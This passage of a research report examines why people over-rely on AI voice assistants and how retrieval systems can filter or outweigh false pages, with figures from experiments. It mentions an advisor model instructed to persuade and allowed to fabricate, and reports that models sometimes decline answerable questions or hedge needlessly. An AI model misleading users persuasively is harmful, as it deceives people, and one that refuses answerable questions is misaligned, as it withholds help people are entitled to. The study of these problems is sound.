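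The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest over-reliance rates. For the last discussion, the researchers picked a question that the student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Each student's advisor had been either right in all four earlier discussions or wrong in all four, and only some students had learned the correct answer after each one. Other students received only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer instead of having a discussion. The table shows how many students accepted the final wrong answer.

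| Type of advice and earlier record | Students told the right answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Discussion, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line message, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line message, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who had learned the right answers through feedback relied much less on an advisor with a bad record. Without feedback, the advisor's record had no measurable effect, since chance could explain the gap between 38% and 48%. Feedback also had a drawback, because students who had seen the advisor proved right four times were the most likely to give up a correct answer when the advisor was finally wrong.

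An earlier experiment in the series shows that ratings can mislead because people can suspect an advisor is unreliable and still follow it. Students who received no feedback judged that an advisor with a record of wrong answers made more mistakes than one with a record of right answers. Yet in the final discussion they adopted the worse advisor's answer 89% of the time and the better advisor's 90% of the time.

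People mostly ask voice assistants about things they don't know, and they may over-rely on the answers more in those cases. In the first experiment, the last question was one the student felt unsure about. When the advisor argued for the wrong answer, 96% of students accepted it if the advisor had been right in all four earlier discussions, and 71% did if it had been right in half of them. These figures come from only 24 and 21 students, respectively.

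Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, instructions an ordinary assistant doesn't have. The one-line messages, which gave no reasons, persuaded far fewer people. Most spoken answers probably fall somewhere between a bare message and a five-minute argument. Even a short explanation can matter. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

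Feedback was less effective in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, where people still over-relied on a chatbot when they were paid for correct answers and given feedback on each puzzle. The chatbot was right or wrong at random, so people could not use its record to tell which answers to doubt. Real assistants are closer to this chatbot than to an advisor that is always wrong. Payment was also not enough in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where wrong advice still made people less willing to admit that they didn't know.

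In everyday life, feedback also comes mainly from easy requests. A listener soon finds out whether a timer went off or whether it rained, but may never learn that an answer about a medicine was wrong. Hundreds of successful timers could therefore lead people to trust the assistant's medical answers more than their accuracy justifies. That is a plausible extension of these results, but the experiments did not test whether trust carries over between kinds of task.

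### Which findings should hold for speech?

People in these experiments typed to the assistants and read the replies, so the rates don't apply directly to voice assistants. Voice users probably also need feedback to notice mistakes, because a person who doesn't know the answer can't recognise a wrong one, whether they read it or hear it. The stable differences between people who check answers and people who don't probably also exist among voice users, since they seem to reflect habits and general trust in chatbots.

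People are less likely to check the same amount with a voice assistant. The 199 people who answered the six multiple-choice questions had a search button and knew that software was recording their browsing. Someone cooking beside a smart speaker has no search button or observer, and may not have their hands free. The video experiment is perhaps the closest match, because watching a clip took time and many people skipped it. Speech itself might also make people slightly more likely to accept an answer, since listeners rated false answers as more credible than readers did.

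Over-reliance will also be harder to observe with voice assistants than with text chatbots. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who relied too much on a text chatbot often copied its replies whole, while more careful users edited what they pasted. A listener who acts on a spoken answer leaves no such trace, so the company can't tell from its records whether they checked it first.

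### People who can't check by looking

Blind people have long experience of checking what machines tell them. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, about apps that describe photographs and read printed text aloud. To check the apps, participants tested them on familiar objects where a mistake would do no harm, used their other senses, asked sighted people, or compared one app or device with another.

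Most of these methods take extra time or another person's help, and they do not always settle the question. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) cite research in which a second app's reading left the question open, and note that by the time someone has found another device or person, "the answer is gone". In their own system, a laptop trackpad vibrates when a finger crosses a place on a map, and a voice answers questions about it. The 14 blind and low-vision people who tried it could check some spoken claims by moving a finger to feel, for example, whether one building was east of another.

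Blind people can check a fact from the web by opening the page with a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, but this takes longer than glancing at the page. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people who followed technical advice from AI tools described having to carry out each instruction, listen to the screen reader's response and often go back to make sure nothing had broken. Tasks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. Trying a wrong instruction could also disrupt the accessibility settings they needed to use the device.

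Long answers take more work to check. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people used Be My AI, an app that answers questions about photographs, for ten days. Its replies were typically ten times as long as the participants' typed or spoken messages. Participants wanted ways to verify answers when the stakes were high.

Naming a source may not be enough to let blind users check an answer. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about scientific documents and points to the parts it used. Its developers say they have not yet tested whether blind readers can check answers effectively this way. Blind and low-vision people also sometimes treat AI as more authoritative than it is, according to research summarised in *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026).

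These interviews and small trials describe how people check answers but don't provide an over-reliance rate. They also mostly concern descriptions of images and places, which are harder to verify without sight than a fact about nosebleeds.

Drivers face a similar problem. They can see a screen but shouldn't read it while driving, so to check an answer they must ask again aloud, ask a passenger or wait until they stop. None of the experiments above tested people while they were driving, so the results can't be used to estimate how often drivers act on a wrong answer.

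### From a false page to a misled listener

The number of people a voice assistant misleads depends on its search results, its language model and its listeners. An example with invented numbers shows how these combine. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 5% of them draw on a false page. The model adopts the false claim in half of those cases, and listeners accept 80% of the resulting wrong answers without checking:

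$$10{,}000\times0.05\times0.50\times0.80=200$$

The search returns 500 false pages, the model turns 250 of them into false answers, and 200 people are misled.

| Change | People misled |
|---|---|
| No change | 200 |
| False pages fall from 5% to 2.5% | 100 |
| Model adopts 25% of false claims instead of 50% | 100 |
| Listeners accept 40% of wrong answers instead of 80% | 100 |
| All three changes together | 25 |

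In this simple model, halving any one factor halves the total, but in practice some factors are much harder to halve than others. For example, a company can change the language model's instructions in a day, but it can't easily change listeners' habits.

Some of these factors have been measured, but in different settings. When told to put documents first, the large models in Zhou and colleagues' trivia tests had an average misleading rate of about 22%. Using 22% instead of 50% would reduce the total from 200 to 88. The 80% figure is close to the rate in the puzzle experiment, where the chatbot's wrong answers were unusually tempting. The 5% figure is the least well supported of the three, because the studies of live search covered few questions or chose topics full of misinformation.

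The calculation also assumes that everyone who checks finds the error. In the example, 50 people check. If half of them find another page with the same mistake, or misread a correct one, the total rises to 225.

The three factors may not be independent, which is a larger problem. On an obscure subject, the assistant is more likely to retrieve a false page, the model is less likely to have learned the correct answer, and the listener is less likely to notice the error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 8,000 of the 10,000 answers are on common subjects and 2,000 are on obscure ones.

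| | Common subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that draw on a false page | 2.5% | 15% |
| Share of false claims the model adopts | 40% | 90% |
| Share of wrong answers that listeners accept | 76% | 96% |
| People misled | 61 | 259 |

The three rates still average 5%, 50% and 80% over all 10,000 questions, but the assistant now misleads 320 people instead of 200. Most of them asked about obscure subjects, which make up only a fifth of the questions. Multiplying averages from separate studies can therefore give a total that is much too low. The total can also be too high, for instance if the model tends to repeat claims so absurd that listeners reject them.

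Dependence also changes what each improvement achieves. Suppose a filter removes half of the 500 false pages, but only the crudest ones. If the model would have adopted 30% of the removed pages, and listeners would have accepted 60% of the resulting answers, the filter spares only 45 people, and the total falls from 200 to 155 rather than to 100.

If a better filter makes the assistant more reliable, people may also become more likely to accept its remaining errors. Students who had seen their advisor proved right four times were similarly more likely to adopt its wrong answer. If acceptance rose from 80% to 90% after the number of false pages had halved, the assistant would mislead about 113 people instead of the 100 it would have misled at 80%.

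## Can the system filter or outweigh unreliable sources?

A company can keep unreliable pages away from the language model or give them less influence over the answer. It can also have the assistant report that sources disagree, or decline to answer when the evidence is too weak. Each approach prevents some false answers but reduces coverage, slows the response or loses some correct answers. The experiments in this section all used text systems, so they cover only the steps before an assistant speaks the answer.

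### Searching only approved sites

The simplest filter is a list of approved sites. For first aid, an assistant might search only health services and medical charities, and for voting deadlines, only official election sites. A list adds no delay, and it removes most blogs and shops before ranking begins. In a data void, a search limited to approved sites returns nothing rather than the sites that invented a claim. Amazon's agreements with news publishers create a similar list for news.

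The main drawback of using only the most reliable sources is that they may not cover the question. A comparison by Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* gives a rough idea of the effect. They built 1,000 artificial sources, each with relevant pages for about 60% of the questions. A system that used only the four most reliable sources answered 68.9% of questions correctly. When it could skip sources with nothing relevant and continue down the reliability ranking until four had answered, it got 76.8% right.

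The loss would probably be larger on the real web, where one site covers far fewer questions. If four approved sites each independently covered 60% of questions, together they would cover 97% (1 − 0.4⁴). If each covered 10%, together they would cover only 34%.

A list of approved pages also doesn't correct mistakes on those pages or stop the assistant from misreading accurate ones, as Alexa did with Full Fact's article on the Northern Lights.

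### A vote weighted by reliability

Weighting keeps the less reliable pages but reduces their influence. Suppose someone asks whether to tip their head back for a nosebleed. A first-aid charity that is right 90% of the time answers no. Two blogs that are each right 60% of the time answer yes, so a simple majority vote picks yes.

For a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a source is its log-odds, the logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong:

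$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.20\qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

The charity's weight of 2.20 exceeds the blogs' combined 0.81, so the weighted vote picks A. The charity's answer favours A by 9 to 1, and each blog's answer favours B by 1.5 to 1. The combined odds are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 80%. This assumes that both answers were equally likely at the start and that the sources err independently.

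Copying violates the assumption that sources are independent. If six sites carry the same weak page and the system counts them as six separate sources, B gets 6 × 0.405, or 2.43, and beats A. If the system counted the page once, A would have an 86% chance of being right.

### How RA-RAG estimates reliability without an answer key

To use such weights, a system has to know how reliable each source is. Human fact-checkers could assess this, but only slowly and for a limited number of sites. Hwang and colleagues' method, RA-RAG, estimates reliability by comparing the sources with one another.

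Before any user asks a question, the developer turns claims in the documents into test questions. A page blaming COVID-19 on 5G networks, for example, yields the question "What causes COVID-19?" For every question, the system then retrieves passages from each source separately, and a language model answers from that source's passages alone or replies "I don't know".

Some of these answers come from the model's memory, which would give a source credit for facts it never published. To prevent this, another program compares each answer with the passages and changes unsupported answers to "I don't know". In a test on trivia questions with irrelevant passages, this filter reduced the share Llama-3-8B answered correctly from 26% to 4%. The system also groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "There are 24 hours in a day" and "Each day has 24 hours".

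At first every source has an equal vote, and the system treats the most popular answer to each question as correct. It then gives each source a reliability score:

$$w_i=\frac{\text{answers from source } i \text{ that match the winning answers}}{\text{questions that source } i \text{ answered}}$$

The system converts these scores into voting weights, holds the vote again and recalculates the scores from the new winning answers. It repeats these steps, without needing anyone to supply the correct answers, until the weights settle or it reaches a set number of rounds.

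When a user asks a question, RA-RAG starts with the source it estimates to be most reliable, skips sources with nothing relevant and stops once four have answered. It gives more weight to answers from more reliable sources and picks the answer with the most total weight. In one case, two sources gave November 2018 as the start date of season eight of the television series *Shameless*, and one gave November 2017. A simple majority vote picked 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the sources for 2018 to be 26% and 32% reliable and the source for 2017 to be 89% reliable, so it picked 2017, which was correct.

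RA-RAG does not use log-odds. Its weight is

$$v_i=N w_i-1$$

where *N* is the number of sources, which is also the largest number of different answers they could give. A source that does no better than picking one of *N* answers at random gets a weight of zero. With only the three sources in the nosebleed example, the charity gets 1.7 and the blogs 0.8 each, so A wins by 1.7 to 1.6. If the developer adds a fourth source with no page on nosebleeds, the weights become 2.6 and 1.4, and B wins by 2.8 to 2.6.

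Agreement between sources deserves more credit when a question has many possible answers. Two mistaken sources always agree on a yes-or-no question but seldom name the same wrong year by chance. If sources spread their mistakes evenly over *K* possible answers, the odds in favour of A in this example are 4 to *K* − 1, so A is the better choice with up to four possible answers and B with six or more. However, RA-RAG's formula uses the number of sources, *N*, instead of the number of possible answers, so a source with no answer can reverse the result, which seems odd. Hwang and colleagues note that developers can cap *N*. With a cap of 2, which suits a yes-or-no question, A wins by 0.8 to 0.4.

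### How well the weighted vote works

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They used 200 questions from each set to estimate source reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to reword Wikipedia passages into accurate documents, and to generate nine wrong answers to each question along with documents supporting them.

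In the hardest test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B answered Natural Questions correctly. Without retrieval, it answered 25.3% correctly.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Weights based on true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
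| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Weighting sources made no real difference when only one was bad, but a large difference when most were. Another published defence, RobustRAG, assumes that most retrieved passages are sound, and its accuracy fell to 20.1% with seven bad sources. On TriviaQA with seven bad sources, ordinary RAG was less accurate than the model alone (54.4% compared with 62.1%), while RA-RAG scored 72.2%.

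In this case, cross-checking can find two good sources among nine because the bad sources rarely agree with one another. When two good sources both answer a question, they give the same answer about 81% of the time. Two bad sources choose independently among nine wrong answers, so they match only about 10% of the time.

Relying on agreement between sources is also RA-RAG's main weakness. If the seven bad sources had copied one another, they would have won nearly every vote, and RA-RAG would have rated them as reliable and the two good sources as unreliable. The researchers generated each source's errors independently, so the experiment did not test copying. A developer could merge near-identical pages before the vote, which would catch cases like the four voice apps that gave the same wrong calorie count in almost the same words. Merging would be less effective against a falsehood that a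 language model had reworded for each site.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news, by checking their claims against pages from Google News. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% from human fact-checking. This is encouraging, but the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so good evidence about them was already online. Verdicts on individual claims were less accurate for the X account (79.5%) than for the politicians (94.9% and 93.2%). The researchers attribute this to a shortage of other sources on recent events.

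### Scoring single facts with ReliableRAG

RA-RAG gives each source one score, but the same source can publish both true and false sentences. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual facts instead. It is designed for questions that require several linked facts, where one false fact can make the answer wrong. One such question asks which cartoon character from 1934 the University of Oregon could use as its mascot after a handshake deal with Walt Disney. Wikipedia pages lead to Donald Duck, but a planted page claims that the deal was about Mickey Mouse.

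A language model first breaks each document into triples, short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". Another model scores each triple's credibility from 0 to 10, judging from its training alone whether the subject and object are real and whether the relation between them is true. Both steps happen before the user asks anything.

When a question arrives, the system ranks the triples by

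$$R=\alpha\times\text{similarity}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{credibility}$$

where similarity is the cosine similarity between the triple and the question. The researchers set *α* to 0.4 after trying a range of values. A language model picks a useful triple from the top of the ranking, and the system adds it to the question and searches for the next. It builds several such chains at once and ends each when the model judges that it has enough to answer the question. The answering model then receives the five best chains, either as triples or as the documents they came from.

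Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three collections and added one AI-written false document per question. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave exactly the right answer when it received triples. In the columns headed "perfect scores", the researchers gave every genuine document a 10 and every false one a 1, which no real system could do. In the last two columns, a model scored the documents.

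| Question set | Ordinary RAG | Best rival, perfect scores | ReliableRAG, perfect scores | Best rival, model's scores | ReliableRAG, model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 19.3% | 50.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% | 40.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12.5% | 30.7% | 45.4% | 28.0% | 29.9% |
| MuSiQue | 3.3% | 20.1% | 29.1% | 16.9% | 19.5% |

The competing methods included dropping low-scoring documents, telling the model each document's score, and using TruthfulRAG. TruthfulRAG filters out conflicting facts without using credibility scores, so the table uses the same results for it in both settings.

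ReliableRAG did far better than ordinary RAG in every case. But when a model did the scoring, it led the best rival by only 1.7 to 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. On HotpotQA, it scored 40.3%, below the 49.9% that ordinary RAG scored when there was no false document.

The scoring model is the weak point. It rated a triple from a genuine document above one from a false document 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For whole documents, the figure was 86%. The figure for triples is lower partly because false documents also contain true facts, which deserve high scores.

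### New topics and new sites

Both methods have trouble with new information. ReliableRAG's scores depend on what a model learned in training, so a model trained before Bernardo Silva's transfer might give a low score to a correct statement about his new club. RA-RAG can use newer documents, but it needs other sources to compare them with. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes RA-RAG hard to apply to specialised subjects. They also warn that a reliable account could be hacked and spread falsehoods before the system updates its score.

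A developer could give new sites a low weight and raise it as their claims prove correct. This works when an established source covers the same subject, but not in a data void, where none does. If only one source answers, the system will choose its answer however low its weight. The system therefore also needs to decline to answer when support falls below a set minimum.

### Noticing that pages disagree

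The assistant could also tell the listener that sources disagree, but that is not always the right response, because different kinds of disagreement call for different answers. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), experts read the Google results for 458 questions and labelled the kind of disagreement they found.

| What the pages contain | Example question | What the answer should do |
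|---|---|---|
| The same answer | When did the Titanic set sail? | Give it directly |
| Different answers that can all be right | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the views neutrally |
| Old and new information | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | Use the latest figure |
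| A false statement | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false page |

Only 5 of the 458 questions returned misinformation. The researchers chose questions likely to produce disagreement, so this count doesn't measure how common false pages are in ordinary searches.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning on, handled conflicting opinions properly only 36.2% of the time, tending to give only one view or heavily favour one. Its success rate rose to 73.3% when it first had to name the kind of disagreement. With that step, its score on questions where the pages agreed fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. Typical mistakes on those questions included unnecessary hedging.

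Telling a model to be balanced achieves less. *ConflictScore* tested GPT-5.4-Mini by having it write reports on 100 subjects from pages that disagreed. On average, 51.3% of the claims in a report were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge and name sources reduced this only to 50.2%, although the scoring method may miss reports that are balanced overall.

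Models did better when a checker showed them exactly where the pages conflicted. On questions about common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%. But the checker can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It changed its answer after the checker pointed to several authoritative-looking pages containing the false claim that chewing it is illegal too.

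Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested newer models on the same collection in October 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly named the kind of disagreement for 70.0% of 406 questions. The researchers also took 96 questions on which the pages agreed and rewrote one page for each to state something false. Gemini reported misinformation for 52.1% of these questions with the rewritten page and for 3.1% with the original pages.

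If false pages are rare, most warnings could be mistaken even with a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 searches return a false page. Gemini would catch about 5 of them and raise about 31 false alarms, so roughly six out of seven warnings would be mistaken. The 3.1% comes from only three questions, so the true proportion of mistaken warnings could be quite different.

It is also unclear whether naming the kind of disagreement improves the final answer. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers with and without its own label for the disagreement. With the label, the share of suitable answers rose from 87.9% to 91.6% when one AI model judged them, but did not change significantly when another did.

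### Declining to answer

When no page supports an answer, the assistant should say so. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with the video game Minecraft, whose developers regularly add new items. Models could search a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, which contained the answers to 700 questions. Another 300 questions were about features that the wiki covered only later.

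One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. The pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that they did not contain the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognised item, so it would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures because an old page can't show that something doesn't exist now.

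Across 27 models, some tested with more than one reasoning setting, the average rate of correctly declining to answer was 17.1% with no search and 56.4% with one search. When models could request up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% and 69.3%). Further searches can return related pages that make a guess look justified. For instance, GPT-OSS 120B declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then answered it after another search returned a passage about Magma Cubes.

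Larger models gave more accurate answers but were no better at declining to answer when they should, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) also found that size barely helped. Training can make models decline more often, but it can also leave many answerable questions unanswered. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to decline, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the 700 answerable questions, leaving about 395 without an answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that many models answered with too little evidence and some declined when they had enough.

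How readily an assistant should decline depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c* and declining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when the probability *p* of being right satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, and 90% if it is nine times as bad. The weighted vote on nosebleeds gave answer A an 80% chance of being right, which would be enough for a trivia question but not for advice that could seriously harm someone. A system would have to estimate *p* well, and the results on declining to answer suggest that current models often can't.

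### Who decides what is reliable?

Critics can object that all these systems give someone power over what listeners hear. The company's staff choose what goes on an approved list, RA-RAG follows the majority of the sources its developer included, and ReliableRAG depends on how its scoring model was trained. Any of these systems could exclude a minority view that is legitimate or later proves right. Khatri and colleagues warn that efficient conflict detection could help someone suppress such views.

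The system could weight sources only for factual questions and present the different views on contested ones, as Cattan and colleagues recommend. That would protect minority views only if the system recognises which questions are contested. Outsiders could also repeat the procedure that produces RA-RAG's scores if the company published its sources and test questions. A list based on reputation is harder to check, and Hwang and colleagues point out that a source's reputation may not match its accuracy.

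A single score can also misrepresent a site whose quality varies. A broadcaster's news reports and comedy segments would get the same weight. Gemini once presented a joke from a Radio France comedy segment as news. RA-RAG lets a developer treat each section or author as a separate source, but then each one has fewer claims to judge it by. If a section gets 18 of 20 test questions right, its true reliability could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

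### The delay in live speech

These checks also make an assistant slower to answer. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on one graphics processor, ordinary RAG took 0.32 seconds per question, while RA-RAG took 1.21 seconds with five sources and 1.82 with 1,000. Having more sources adds little time because the system stops after four have answered. Estimating the reliability of 1,000 sources took nearly 15 hours, but a company can do that in advance.

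ReliableRAG also does much of its work in advance, which suits a fixed collection of documents. An assistant that fetched a new page during a conversation would have to split the page into triples and score them while the listener waited. The checker from *ConflictScore* took about 9.7 seconds per item, far too long for most spoken exchanges.

Smaller models can shorten the wait. Khatri and colleagues tested eleven "decision models", which choose among fixed options instead of writing text. These took 0.26 to 0.72 seconds to classify a disagreement, compared with 2.18 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Perplexity's Decider v1.2, one of the eleven, was right 66.7% of the time. When the researchers sent Gemini the quarter of questions where Decider's confidence was lowest, accuracy rose to 70.2%, about the same as Gemini's own 70.0%. This would add about one second on average, but listeners whose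 questions went to Gemini would wait about 2.6 seconds before the assistant began to compose its answer.

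## Can the way an answer is spoken reduce over-reliance?

Even a good filter lets some wrong answers through, and then only the listener can catch them. An assistant could help by naming its source, saying when an answer is uncertain, or sending evidence to a phone. These measures take up the listener's time and can also make people reject correct answers. A useful measure makes people accept fewer wrong answers without also making them reject more correct ones.

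### One answer in three versions

The table gives an invented answer to the nosebleed question, with its length at 150 words a minute.

| Version | Spoken answer | Length | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Sit up, lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for ten minutes. | 15 words, 6 seconds | What to do |
| With source | According to the health service's first-aid page, updated this year, sit up, lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for ten minutes. | 25 words, 10 seconds | Also where the advice comes from and how recent it is |
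| With source and uncertainty | The same, followed by: I'm confident about leaning forward, but sources give different times, from ten to fifteen minutes. | 40 words, 16 seconds | Also which detail is in doubt |

The longest version limits the doubt to one detail. Opening with "I'm not sure, but" would take only four words, but it would also cast doubt on the sound advice to lean forward.

An extra ten seconds matters in a spoken answer. *Drivers of trust in generative AI powered voice assistants* notes that design guidelines for voice assistants favour concise answers, which may leave too little room for the information people need to judge an AI's answer. In *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), 218 people used weather forecasts to decide whether to salt icy roads. Decisions took 51 seconds on average with a spoken forecast of about 30 seconds, and 36 seconds with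 the same words in writing. In 69% of cases, people played the recording only once.

Researchers have tested most of the possible measures on screens, and only some of them in speech.

| Measure | Evidence from speech | Evidence from screens |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the source | Ratings of credibility | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Expressing uncertainty | Decisions based on weather forecasts | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |
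| Sending links or passages | None found | Clicks and acceptance |
| Offering a second view | None found | Fact-checking tasks |
| A less human voice or neutral manner | Ratings and decisions | Warm and neutral chatbots |
| A warning beforehand | None found | Political opinions |

There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether spoken attribution or spoken uncertainty reduces acceptance of false answers.

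### Naming the source aloud

Listeners in the Yoursearch experiments rated answers lower when they named a weak source, but not when they named no source. Naming sources may therefore help most when the source is poor, which is also when a company has the least incentive to name it.

In the screen experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Adding three links to a bare answer worked as a safeguard should, raising agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowering agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%.

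Much of the benefit may have come from opening the links, though, and 189 of the 308 people never did. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they left the links unopened, and 19.5% if there were no links. People chose whether to click, so these figures don't prove that clicking caused the improvement. But listeners can't open a spoken source name, so it might achieve only the smaller gain seen with unopened links.

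The links in that experiment also led mostly to accurate pages, which contradicted the AI's wrong answers. If the assistant repeats an error from its source, the cited page would confirm the wrong answer, and the listener's only clue would be the source's name or age. Citations can also increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

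### Saying how certain the answer is

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of expressing doubt in writing. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants saw answers from an AI search engine that answered half the questions correctly. In two groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but…"). The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's.

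| Wording | Right answers, no hedge | Right answers, hedge | Wrong answers, no hedge | Wrong answers, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| General | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Both hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones, even though the hedges were random and so didn't indicate which answers were wrong. This is probably because people checked the answers. They were free to use any website, and the share who reported doing their own search rose from 23.0% to 34.1% when an answer had a first-person hedge. Someone holding a bleeding nose may hear the same hedge from a voice assistant and be unable to check the answer.

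First-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. People who saw these hedges accepted 56.4% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67.0% in a group that never saw a hedge. However, they were less keen to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). The exact percentages are uncertain because the analysis that separated right and wrong answers was exploratory and covered only eight questions.

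Other evidence suggests that hedges may lower trust in answers without helping people tell correct ones from incorrect ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot answer, such as correct or incorrect advice on watering a snake plant. Participants who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a sign of low confidence rated it 3.62. Average ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by about the same amount. A sign of low confidence lowered ratings of correct answers about as much as ratings of incorrect ones.

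Listeners may also misunderstand what a stated confidence level means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A spoken phrase about the evidence, such as "most health sites agree", avoids some of this confusion.

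In the closest test using speech, hedging made no measurable difference to people's decisions or trust. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, used the same road-salting task with 109 people, who heard each forecast, read it or saw it as a chart. Some spoken forecasts were plain, while others were hedged with words such as "might" and "could potentially", short pauses before the numbers and slower speech. People trusted the spoken forecasts most, but when the risk of ice was high, those who heard them left roads unsalted more often than those who saw a chart.

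Both versions gave the same range of temperatures, so the extra hedges told listeners little new. A forecast is also openly uncertain, so a hedge might stand out more in an answer about first aid, which sounds like settled fact. Intonation may be the best way to convey doubt without extra words. In the small pilot studies for this experiment, a rising, question-like tone was a clearer sign of uncertainty than pauses or a change in average pitch.

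### Sending evidence to a screen

An assistant could keep its spoken answer short and send the evidence to a phone. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence by having 162 people judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third read an explanation by a language model. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance.

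| Evidence | Time per correct judgement | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

The explanations saved time but led people to miss most of the errors. The paragraphs helped people catch more errors but also led them to reject about one right answer in six. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may reject an answer when a few paragraphs don't contain enough to confirm it.

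This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. But the result matters for speech because the easiest way to check a spoken answer is to ask the assistant why it is true, and the reply will be another fluent explanation, possibly based on the same false page.

The figures also come only from people who looked at the evidence, since Irons and colleagues excluded those who mostly didn't. Many voice assistant users would never pick up their phone to check the evidence. Even people already at a screen seldom open sources. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people researched a disputed topic with an AI search tool and wrote a short essay. Across four ways of displaying sources, the average number of source clicks per session ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. People whose sources stayed in view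 in a sidebar agreed more with the claim they were researching than people who saw no sources. That was one significant result among many comparisons, but it suggests that a visible list of sources can persuade people who don't read them. Sending a short passage instead of a link would at least remove the need to click.

### Offering a second view

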